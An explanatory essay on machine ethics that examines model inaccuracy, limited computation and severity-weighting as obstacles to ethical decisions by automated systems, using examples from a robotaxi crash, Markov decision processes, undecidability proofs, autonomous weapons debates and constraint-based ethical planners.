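# Model inaccuracy, limited computation and severity-weighting as obstacles to ethical decisions by automated systems

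## What an automated ethical decision requires, and the three obstacles

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how to build machines that act ethically without a person directing each act. The field has grown as people have handed more consequential work to software. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) surveys 48 machine ethics systems and lists drivers, credit assessors, doctors and soldiers among the people whose work machines are taking over. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists medicine, defence and engineering as areas of practical application. Most of these are critical domains, where a mistake can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood. The field's results are hard to compare because, as of 2023, it had no benchmarks, either general or for a single domain. *On the Computational Complexity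 of Ethics* (2023) therefore concludes that a prototype's success is weak evidence about anything beyond its own experiment.

A machine can reach an unethical decision even when everyone who designed it agrees on what is right. Its model of the situation may be wrong. It may lack the time or computing power to work out the consequences of its options. Or it may have no sound way to represent how severe each ethical consideration is.

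A driverless car that has hit something it cannot identify and stopped in a traffic lane must either stay there or pull over to the kerb. If it hit a traffic cone, it should pull over, because a stationary car in a live lane blocks traffic and risks a second crash. If it hit a pedestrian who is now under the chassis, pulling over may kill her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the robotaxi company filed with the American road-safety regulator, describes software that pulled over after some collisions and stayed put after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact fell and how severe the collision seemed. In October 2023, the software pulled a car over with a pedestrian underneath it.

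To choose well, the car needs an accurate account of what happened, a timely prediction of what each action would lead to, and some measure of how much worse it is to injure a person than to block a lane. Staying put is one of the two options, so doing nothing is also a choice. The industry's term for the state a car seeks by pulling over, "minimal risk condition", does not settle which option is better. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

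An example with invented numbers shows how the three needs fit together. Suppose blocking the lane does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 1,000. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Every outcome here is a harm, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected harm. If p is the probability that a person is under the car, the expected harm is 1,000 × p for pulling over and 1 for staying, so the car should pull over only if p is below one in a thousand.

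Now suppose the evidence supports a p of one in ten. Software that estimates p at one in ten thousand will wrongly pull over. Software that estimates p correctly but rates dragging a person at 5 units will also pull over, because 0.1 × 5 is less than 1. Software with both numbers right will still pull over if its default manoeuvre begins before it has finished the comparison. The calculation multiplies probability by severity, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the result.

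From here on, "risk" means probability multiplied by severity, unless another measure is named. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a 1,000-unit harm is therefore the same risk as a certain 1-unit harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025), but doesn't specify how to combine them.

### The obstacles, and two problems they are not

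A world model is the system's representation of the present situation and of what each action would probably lead to. Model inaccuracy means that this model differs from the world in a way that can change which action the system picks. If a car records a red van as orange, the error doesn't count as model inaccuracy because it doesn't affect any of the car's decisions.

Limited computation means that a system has too little time, memory or processing power to evaluate all the options and their consequences before acting. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, whose ethical decisions have to be efficient as well as competent. A correct decision about which way to turn is useless if the ambulance has already passed the junction. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them,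 studies how quickly those resources grow as a problem gets bigger.

Severity is how bad a harm is, or how grave a breach of duty, apart from how probable it is. The definition includes both because a person may do wrong without doing harm, as in Douglas and colleagues' example of a reckless driver who hits nobody. Severity-weighting is any method that lets graver considerations count for more in a decision, whether by numbers, ranks, limits or words. The obstacle is the lack of a sound method. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, show how easily a plausible method can go wrong. If an injury is scored at −10 and a death at −100, ten injuries become exactly as bad as a death, which is not what most people think.

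These obstacles are distinct from disagreement about which moral theory is correct. Kolker and colleagues distinguish outcome uncertainty, which is doubt about what an action will lead to, from moral uncertainty, which is doubt about which theory should be used to judge it. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) gives a constructed example showing that the first kind of problem can arise without the second. A platform is trying to reduce polarisation among five users: two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" between the groups. It can sanction the extremists alone or the extremists and the connector. Sanctions also cause resentment, which fades slowly.

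A planner that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too. A planner that looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone because its forecast is long enough to include the backlash, and over an unlimited future this is the better choice (a score of −0.63 against −0.96). Both planners have the same values and the same accurate model of how the users influence one another, and differ only in how much computation they use. An example with five users and chosen parameters cannot show how often such reversals happen in practice, but it does show that having the same values does not prevent them.

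The same example shows that one obstacle can cause another. If the planner saves computation by treating the extremists and the connector as a single group, it must treat all three alike, so it cannot spare the connector however far ahead it looks. The model is inaccurate because computation is limited, and a better sensor would not fix that.

The remedies for the three obstacles assume a designer who wants the right outcome but fails to get it. They don't address systems built for bad ends. If a lender wants software to steer poor applicants into loans they cannot repay, a more accurate model of the applicants, a faster processor and a more precise weighting of the harm of financial ruin would all make the software better at doing so.

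### Decisions that take more than one step

The car's choice needed a single comparison. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* observes that most research on morality also considers one choice with known outcomes, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley that will certainly kill someone. Real driving involves uncertain outcomes and several layers of choices, as do medical treatment and lending.

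The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process. It models a decision as a set of possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward or penalty for each move. A policy specifies which action to take in each state and, where time is short, at each moment. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

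Kolker and colleagues work through a case from the philosophical literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his next supply is two hours away. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. In each hour that Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6. If he takes the insulin, both survive with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. Let each death count as −10. The expected value of taking the insulin at once is then

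0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Waiting one hour scores 0.6 × (−10) = −6, only slightly worse than taking the insulin immediately, but Hal has to survive two hours. His chance of surviving both by waiting is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so always waiting scores 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin scores −6 + 0.4 × (−5) = −8. Under this scoring, the best policy is to take the insulin immediately, by a much wider margin than the one-hour comparison suggested. The scoring gives no weight to the theft. If a rule against stealing outranks any number of lives, Hal must wait. Such a ranking, in which no amount of a lower consideration can outweigh a higher one, is called lexical priority.

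Each obstacle affects a different part of this formalism. Model inaccuracy affects the states and the transition probabilities, so the 0.6 may really be 0.3. Limited computation affects the search for the best policy, which is trivial for Hal's two hours but takes much more computation as the number of states and steps grows. Severity-weighting affects the rewards, where someone had to assign −10 to a death.

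### Three families of moral theory

Philosophers usually sort theories of right action into three families, and Tolmeijer and colleagues explain them with one example. Teenagers are harassing an elderly man on the subway, and a woman helps him. A consequentialist judges acts by their results, and approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist judges acts by rules and duties, and approves because there is a duty to help people in distress. A virtue ethicist looks at the character an act displays, and sees benevolence and courage in the woman's.

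The families place different demands on a machine. *Automated Kantian Ethics (2022)*, which builds a duty-based reasoner, argues that consequentialism requires far more knowledge about the world because it has to evaluate the state of affairs that follows an action. Tolmeijer and colleagues list practical difficulties for consequentialist machines that closely match the three obstacles: consequences are hard to identify in advance, utility is hard to quantify, and calculating it can take too much computation.

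A system that follows duties still faces these obstacles. A car under an absolute duty never to drive over a person still has to detect that a person is there. Duties also conflict, and a designer who ranks or weighs them to settle the conflict faces the problem of severity-weighting again. Virtue ethics has seen little use in machines, partly because nobody can identify a virtue from a few observed actions. The choice among the three families of ethical theory hardly matters in the car's case, because all three condemn dragging a pedestrian along the road to clear a lane.

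### Explicit and implicit ethics

The philosopher James Moor proposed a classification of ethical machines that the field still uses. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics in its software as such, but its design reflects ethical concerns; an aircraft autopilot, built to deliver passengers safely, is one. An explicit ethical agent draws on moral premises in the course of deciding. It acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics, as Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* puts the difference. (Moor's other two classes are machines that merely have ethical side effects, and full ethical agents, of which humans are so far the only accepted examples.)

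*Have a break from making decisions, have a MARS* (2021) distinguishes implicit from explicit ethical agents by who does the moral reasoning. For an implicit agent, human designers do it beforehand. Judging by the recall report, Cruise's collision software seems to have been implicit, with features of the impact determining the response and any weighing of pedestrians against traffic done in advance by its designers. An explicit agent would have represented both considerations and compared them while the car was on the road.

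The obstacles therefore arise at different times. An implicit system needs little computation when it acts, but its designers must have foreseen the situation. An explicit system can evaluate a situation that nobody foresaw if it has enough time and a usable representation of severity. Both need accurate information about what is under the car.

Machine learning makes it harder to distinguish implicit from explicit ethical agents. A network trained on examples of careful driving holds whatever ethics it has implicitly, in its parameters, but Moor thought training might also produce an explicit agent. The distinction therefore depends on whether moral considerations are part of how a system decides, rather than on how it acquired its ethics.

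### Three views of the obstacles

Some argue that these obstacles disqualify machines from making ethical decisions at all. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the broadest argument for this view. It claims that any computing device must sometimes fail to identify which of two choices is moral, even when it has all the relevant information.

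A second group of researchers thinks explicit ethical planning can handle the obstacles. They write moral theories or constraints into a Markov decision process and use an algorithm to search for an acceptable policy. Kolker and colleagues are in this group, though they recommend their planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

Kanwal and colleagues take a third position, that every agent with finite resources, including a person, has to approximate. They therefore judge a moral strategy by how far its choices fall short of an unlimited reasoner's, comparing strategies that have the same resources. Agents can do some of the approximating in advance, through learning.

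These camps disagree about how accurate a world model must be before a machine may act on it, and how much computation the machine can skip and still reach the right answer. They also disagree about whether severity can be measured on a scale, and how to combine it with probability when the worst outcomes are rare. Finally, they disagree about deferral, in which the system passes a decision to a person instead of making it. A loan application can wait for a human reviewer, but the stopped car can wait only if staying where it is does no harm.

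## The view that machines should not make these decisions

James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) responds in part to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who held that nobody should give a computer the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. Weizenbaum granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept, because a computer is always an outsider to human concerns.

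Moor thought this confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may know little about a community and still treat its sick better than anyone who lives there. Moor held that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question. Where every decision is plainly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, testers can judge the computer by its record alone. Where experts disagree about the right answer, testers also have to examine the reasons it gives. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, could explain its recommendations, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found them acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

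Moor considered whether there might be decisions that even a competent computer should never make, and he tested three general rules. The first was that computers should never make decisions people want to make themselves. He rejected it because a computer might diagnose illness so much better than doctors that many people would die if doctors kept making the decisions. The second was that computers should never make decisions people make better. This rule fails when the work is so dangerous or tedious that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence. The third was that computers should never make decisions people cannot override. Against this, Moor imagined computers that drive far more safely than people do, with accidents rising sharply whenever a human takes over.

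The only prohibition Moor kept was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which take priority. Severity-weighting sets such priorities, because it requires deciding how many injuries are as bad as a death. On Moor's account, people have to make that decision, though a machine may apply it.

### From a guarantee to sufficient reliability

Moor credits machines only with competence that has been demonstrated, so his position leaves much room for objection. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that building ethics into machines may make ethical behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. He attributes this to the nature of ethics, the computational limits of any agent and the complexity of the world. The last two are close to the obstacles of limited computation and model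 inaccuracy. Brundage adds that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society.

Tolmeijer and colleagues reply that limited knowledge and computing power are less of a problem for a machine built for one narrow domain, though they accept that risks remain. Their reply is stronger for software that matches kidneys to patients, which can ignore almost everything else, than for a self-driving car, which can encounter almost anything on the road.

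The lack of a guarantee about how a machine will behave cannot be enough to disqualify it, because nobody can guarantee how a surgeon will behave either. A more defensible standard is sufficient reliability. With that standard, the argument has three premises: a machine may take over a critical decision only if it errs rarely enough, given how severe its errors would be; whoever deploys it must show this; and nobody has shown it for the decision in question. The conclusion is that the machine should not make that decision yet.

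Meeting the standard takes a definition of an error, a tolerable rate and a great many tests. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one grave error in 10,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly that, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 30,000. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit therefore needs some 30,000 decisions in a row without a grave error. The trials also have to resemble the situations the machine will face, and a substantial change to the software means starting again. A large lender could collect that many cases, though it might wait years to learn which loans failed. It is hard to see where 30,000 realistic tests of whether a soldier is surrendering would come from.

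Where experts cannot agree on what counts as an error, testers cannot count errors and must fall back on Moor's second kind of evidence, the quality of the machine's reasons. None of this rules machines out permanently. An argument for doing so would have to show that some failures would persist after any amount of testing and improvement.

### The undecidability arguments

Matthias Englert, Sandra Siebert and Martin Ziegler attempt this in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They work through four versions of the trolley problem to reach a case in which a machine fails even though it has all the information and no chance is involved.

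In the first case, a trolley will hit a group of children unless you divert it towards some workmen. Neither option is simply right. In the second, a notorious villainess stands at a switch, apparently about to send the trolley into the workmen, and you can stop her only by shooting her. Unknown to you, she is about to change her mind. In the third, she does pull the lever, but the switch has rusted solid, so shooting her does needless harm. The paper accepts that these cases are too hard for people as well as machines. The first requires comparing harms, and in the other two the agent doesn't know what will happen.

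The fourth case is different. The villainess, who claims to have reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch and hands over its source code, which contains everything a robot guard needs to decide whether to release her. The robot must release her if the software is sound, and hold her if any input, such as a particular date or sequence of signals, would make the software send a trolley onto a track where people are working.

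The robot's difficulty comes from the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work of 1936 made famous. The problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. No such procedure can exist. To see why, suppose someone had written one, called Checker. We could then write a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary then runs for ever if Checker returns yes and stops if it returns no.

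Contrary is then given its own code as input. If it stops, Checker must have returned "no", which was wrong. If it runs forever because Checker returned "yes", Checker was wrong again. Otherwise, Checker never returns an answer, which is also a failure. Running a program and watching it can't show that it will never stop, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

Englert and colleagues connect the halting problem to the switch by building switch software from any program B and its input. The software receives a signal n characters long, runs the first n steps of B, and sends the trolley towards the workers if B has stopped by then. Otherwise it leaves the track alone. Some signal will therefore send the trolley towards the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always tell safe switch software from deadly software could solve the halting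 problem, which is impossible, so no such robot can exist. The switch software always finishes quickly, so the guard would face the same problem even if the engineer promised that it contained no endless loops.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that no algorithm gets every case right. Any algorithm will fail on infinitely many programs, but it may still fail on very few of those it is actually given. The paper notes that the bad cases might be rare and contrived, and that "most" programs is hard to define when there are infinitely many. It also does not claim that a human guard would do better. Moor had already argued in 1979 that the halting problem seems to apply to people as well, and that a computer would probably be better than a person at judging whether a complicated program stops.

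The robot can also choose which mistake to risk. It could release the engineer only if she supplies a computer-checkable proof that her software never endangers anyone. If the proof system is sound and the specification is correct, the robot would never release an engineer whose software is deadly, though it might detain an innocent one who had no proof. Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require such proofs for real systems. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a search could in principle find the answer, but it may take impossibly long. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* examines this obstacle of limited computation.

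In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) applies the halting problem to the reasoning of an explicit ethical machine that has inferred its principles from data. He argues that, to act morally, the machine must check that each new action fits its existing commitments and must reach a timely decision in every situation. His example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has already locked onto an airbase when civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. If its reassessment never finishes, the drone carries out the strike it chose earlier. No "Moral Checking Machine", as he calls it, could establish in advance for every such case that the reassessment will finish. Passamonti concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, but grants that it may well be able to compute many of its decisions.

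This argument is weaker than the one about the switch. Engineers may still be able to check this particular program even though no procedure can check every program. An ordinary feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input and then stops, although Passamonti says his conclusion holds for neural networks too. Engineers can also put a time limit on any calculation. The drone would still sometimes fail to reach an answer, but its designers could have it abort instead of strike when time ran out. The danger in his example comes from the choice of default, much as it did with the car that pulled over by default. Passamonti says that a human operator would always decide, but he offers no proof of this, and people do freeze. Finally, whether the drone should be allowed to decide is a separate question from whether it is a moral agent, because a machine that is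 not a moral agent might still kill fewer civilians than a tired operator.

### The human who would otherwise decide

If nobody decides perfectly, a machine should be compared with the person it would replace. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), Vincent Conitzer first concedes to objectors that moral reasoning has no widely accepted mathematical framework, unlike logic, probability and strategy, which have precise ones. He then lists seven reasons why people may automate moral decisions anyway, and considers the risk of each.

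| Reason | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A car must brake hard or swerve around a crash just ahead | No inherent limit on the harm, because nobody can review the decision first |
| Scale | Choosing which of millions of users see a sensitive advertisement | Limited, if people regularly review a sample |
| Complex optimisation | Matching kidney donors with patients | Limited, because people can compare the result with a human-made match |
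| Better world models | Proposing a drug or treatment whose effects people predict poorly | Significantly higher, where people cannot follow the reasons |
| Transparency of process | Allocating scarce medical resources by a policy set in advance | Overruling the system loses much of the benefit, and a promise not to overrule it raises the risk |
| Poor human judgement in the moment | Holding back an email written after a night's drinking | Higher where nobody can review the decision, limited where another person can |
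| Economic efficiency | A health hotline choosing which callers reach a person | Limited, if people review decisions periodically |

Speed and better world models, two of Conitzer's reasons for automating decisions, apply when people face the same obstacles and cannot work out the answer in time or predict the consequences. They are also among the reasons for which Conitzer sees the greatest risk, because someone who cannot make a decision well will often be unable to check it. So a machine's advantage over people can be largest where their supervision is least useful. Conitzer does not claim that any of his reasons is enough to justify automation in a particular case.

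People who might be subject to these decisions do compare machines with humans, and they don't always prefer humans. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about software that predicts a risk. Each person considered one of four scenarios: the risk of heart disease when setting an insurance premium, a bad hire when choosing job applicants, reoffending when setting a prison sentence, or default when setting a mortgage rate. They rated how acceptable it would be for a human, and for an automated system, to assess the risk.

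For job applications, 75.8 per cent of participants found human assessment acceptable and 44.3 per cent found automated assessment acceptable. The figures were 72.5 and 46.2 per cent for mortgages, and 45.7 and 32.9 per cent for prison sentences, where neither kind of judge was acceptable to a majority. For insurance they were 49 and 48 per cent, with no significant preference. The gap was widest for jobs, not prison sentences, which suggests that people did not mainly object to machines deciding grave matters.

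Participants' comments suggest why. Many said that software would miss facts absent from the data, such as the circumstances of immigrants and gig workers without a long credit history, or the fact that an offender has changed. Others worried that a system trained mostly on middle-aged men would misjudge women, or that nobody would notice a mistake or take responsibility for it. These are largely complaints about model inaccuracy and accountability. Participants also complained that human decision-makers are subject to prejudice, bad moods and pressure to meet quotas. When Bosri and colleagues made them choose between accuracy and equal treatment of groups, 68 to 80 per cent favoured accuracy, depending on the scenario. However, the study measures what people find acceptable in hypothetical cases, so it cannot show whether humans or machines would make fewer mistakes in real ones.

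### Lethal weapons

The view that machines should not decide has its largest organised following when the decision is whether to kill. Autonomous weapons have no agreed definition, and Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes a spectrum from full human control to none. The Bumblebee drone, which Ukraine uses against Russia, can complete an attack by itself after a person selects the target. Such weapons were still less accurate than skilled humans when the article appeared.

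Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot read subtle clues to a person's intentions. This is a form of model inaccuracy in which an error can kill someone. The organisation adds that it would be hard to hold any operator or developer responsible, because the systems are opaque and unpredictable.

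The undecidability argument is also stronger in war than elsewhere, because an enemy has good reason to seek out the contrived cases that may hardly ever come up in lending. Englert and colleagues imagine terrorists who take over the software of driverless convoys, and army drones that inspect the code of suspect vehicles and use deadly force only if the code is malicious. They conclude that it is best never to develop lethal autonomous weapons. They also warn that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a massacre as a malfunction that had been mathematically proved unavoidable.

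In February 2026 reliability became an issue in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the department already used Claude widely, including for intelligence analysis and simulation. But the company would not let its models power fully autonomous weapons, because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". A source close to Anthropic told the press that the models behave unpredictably in novel situations, which in combat could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation (Shah, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, 2026). This is the argument from sufficient reliability, which would no longer apply if the systems became reliable enough.

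According to Shah, the Pentagon's answer was about who sets the limits. Its spokesman said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement and wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. But it is not obvious what the law requires. According to Transformer, the American directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit them but calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Human Rights Watch's reading, a January 2026 Pentagon memo appears to drop even that.

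The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI signed an agreement with a stated ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In September a court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, as Antipov reported in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026). The ruling concerned Anthropic's defence contracts and is not evidence for or against its models' ability to recognise a civilian.

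Governments have not agreed on the matter either. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules on autonomous weapons within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference makes decisions by consensus. It gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

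The International Committee of the Red Cross wants international law to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Better engineering might one day make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first prohibition, but the second would still apply to a weapon that targeted people, even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

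## The view that explicit ethical planning can handle the obstacles

Moor held that where experts disagree about the right answer, testers must examine a machine's reasons as well as its record. They can do that only if they have access to the reasons. Researchers who favour explicit ethical planning therefore write the ethics into the planner as a separate, readable part of the program, and use a search algorithm to find a plan that complies with it. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik describe the field's general aim as enabling autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and societal norms of their environment.

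One argument for explicit ethical planning is that people expect an explanation when something important is at stake. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, observe that drivers tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explaining why. They doubt that people would be as tolerant of a system that violated their privacy and could not explain why.

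Explicit rules are also easier to check. Dennis and Fisher describe Ethan, a program that chose between emergency plans for unmanned aircraft. Each plan was labelled with the principles it would break, such as a rule of the air or the duty not to hit people, and Ethan ranked the plans by a written policy. Its developers tested it with model checking, which works through every possible run of a program in a simplified model. They confirmed that Ethan picked a plan that broke a principle only when all the other plans were worse.

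Writing the ethics down can also expose omissions. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) gives the example of a car with a duty to keep to its lane. The duty protects the passengers and other motorists, but may neglect cyclists, pedestrians and construction workers. A designer who has to list everyone whose welfare counts is less likely to forget these groups.

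### Ethics as a constraint

Suppose a designer wants a car to merge into traffic quickly but considerately. The obvious method is to reward speed, penalise inconsiderate moves, and have the car maximise the total, but a large enough gain in speed will then outweigh the penalty. If each second saved earns 1 point and cutting in loses 20, the car will cut in whenever doing so saves more than 20 seconds.

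Nashed and colleagues keep the two apart, using a framework they had introduced in an earlier paper. Their "ethically compliant autonomous system" has a decision model for the task, usually a Markov decision process, and a moral principle, written ρ, which is either true or false of any given policy. It also has an "ethical context", meaning whatever information the principle needs. For a simple principle this may be a list of forbidden states, and for a more demanding one it includes a model of the other people involved. The planner then solves

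maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to ρ(π) being true,

where V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. No amount of reward can buy a violation, because the search never considers a policy that breaks the principle.

One of their principles is a version of the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would want them to treat you. The ethical context lists the states that each other driver might be in and how good each state is for that driver. It also gives the probability that a driver is in each of those states, given where the car is, and the probability that a move by the car will shift the driver from one state to another. From these the planner works out two numbers for each driver i. Now(i, s) is the driver's expected value as things stand when the car is in state s, and After(i, s, a) is the driver's expected value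 once the car has taken action a. The principle is

Now(i, s) − After(i, s, π(s)) ≤ τ, for every driver i and every state s.

Here π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, and the tolerance τ is the largest loss the car may impose on anyone with one move.

In an invented example, a driver in the other lane expects to wait three more time steps, which gives her a value of −3. If the car carries on, her value drops to −3.6, and if it lets her in, her value rises to −2. Carrying on lowers her value by 0.6, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.5 and so breaks the principle. The solver therefore sets the number of times the policy may carry on in that state to zero and finds the best of the remaining policies.

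The separation also lets the designers measure how much expected reward the system loses by following the ethical principle. They solve the problem with and without the principle, and take the largest difference in expected reward in any state. Nashed and colleagues call this the price of morality. They chose the largest difference rather than the average so that many small losses would not hide large losses in a few states.

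### When no policy satisfies the principle

Nashed and colleagues tested three principles on a simulated road where two lanes merge into one, with two cars queuing in each lane. Each car loses a point every time step until it merges. A car with the right of way can yield or continue, and without any principle it always continues.

Besides the Golden Rule, they tried act utilitarianism, which requires an action whose total value for all drivers is within τ of the best available. They also tried a principle based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose as if they did not know their own circumstances. This principle requires the car and the other drivers to do about equally well in situations that match except for some fact, such as which lane each is in. The table shows the behaviour each tolerance produced.

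| Principle | No policy found | Always gives way | Sometimes gives way | Never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | – | below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
| Golden Rule | – | – | below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |

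Act utilitarianism always yields a policy, even when every action is terrible, because some action always has the highest total. The Golden Rule can fail to yield one because it protects each driver separately. When the researchers added the risk of accidents, every action in at least one state endangered another driver too much. The principle has to hold in every state, so this ruled out all policies, and the program returned nothing.

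When a planner finds no acceptable policy, Nashed and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it gives practitioners a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all. That seems right for planning done before the car is sold. But a car already on the road has to do something, and if its planner finds no acceptable policy, it falls back on whatever default its engineers have provided.

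The accident case also shows that the result depends heavily on the tolerance. At 0.49 the program accepts no policy, and at 0.50 it accepts the policy the car would have followed without any ethics. Someone has to choose that number, and the choice determines how severe a loss to another driver must be before the car is forbidden to cause it. The designer still has to measure severity, even though the framework prevents trading it against speed.

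The results also slightly weaken the argument that explicit planning helps because people can inspect its principles. Raising the tolerance sometimes changed the policy without changing the price of morality, and Nashed and colleagues concede that it remains hard to predict exactly which policy a principle will produce. For example, someone can read the Golden Rule formula and still not know whether the car will give way.

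### Judging a plan by how it might end

Kolker, Dennis and their colleagues wanted a planner that always returns a decision, even when every option wrongs someone. They also objected to scoring all outcomes on one scale, where enough injuries count as much as a death. They used hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for making moral decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines each way a choice might turn out, looks back from that outcome, and asks whether the choice can still be defended.

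Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, illustrate the method with an example of Hansson's. You can have an apple, or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If you toss and lose, you have nothing, but you can defend the choice because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance. So you should toss the coin. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have known. Kolker and colleagues use "negative retrospection" to mean that a decision was flawed given what the agent knew at the time.

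The 2023 version handled single decisions, and Kolker and colleagues extended it to whole policies in 2025. For each policy, the program lists every history, or possible course of events, with its probability. It then generates a standard argument from the perspective of the end of each history: it was right to use this policy in the starting state, and the policy led to this history with this probability. Every argument stands by default.

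The program next looks for attacks between arguments that support different policies. Call the policies A and B. An argument from a history of A attacks an argument from a history of B if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

1. Did B's history violate the moral theory when A's history did not?
2. Was there a greater expectation that B would violate the theory than that A would?

For a utilitarian theory, the two questions are whether A's history had greater utility than B's and whether A had greater expected utility than B. A yes to the first gives grounds for complaint, and a yes to the second means those grounds were foreseeable. If you lose the coin toss, you have grounds for complaint because you could have had an apple, but the complaint fails on the second question.

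A policy's non-acceptability is, roughly, the probability that it ends in a history whose argument is under attack. The program picks a policy with zero non-acceptability if one exists. Otherwise, the situation is a moral dilemma, and the program picks the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

Several moral theories can generate attacks in the same problem. Stakeholders such as owners, regulators and affected people rank the theories, with ties allowed (a "weak" ranking). A lower-ranked theory cannot generate attacks on a policy that is better under a higher-ranked theory. This restriction does not apply between theories of equal rank, where the score determines the outcome.

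### Hal's choice, with and without a duty not to steal

Kolker and colleagues call Hal's dilemma the Lost Insulin case. Stealing at once has the highest expected value, but applying hypothetical retrospection also requires the possible histories. If Hal waits, he dies in the first hour with probability 0.6, dies in the second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and survives with probability 0.16. If he steals, there are four possible histories: Hal and Carla both live, only Hal dies, only Carla dies, or both die.

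If only utility counts, nothing can attack stealing, because no other policy has a higher expected value, so stealing has a non-acceptability of 0. The two histories in which Hal waits and dies are attacked by the one in which he steals and both live, so waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.6 + 0.24 = 0.84. Hal should therefore steal.

If the example also includes a duty not to steal, equal in rank to utility, every history that follows from stealing breaks that duty and no history that follows from waiting does. The arguments for waiting therefore attack all four arguments for stealing. The probabilities of those four arguments add up to 1, so stealing scores 1. Hal should wait, because waiting still has the lower score, 0.84.

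| Policy | Expected value | Non-acceptability, utility only | Non-acceptability, with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | −5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Wait both hours | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

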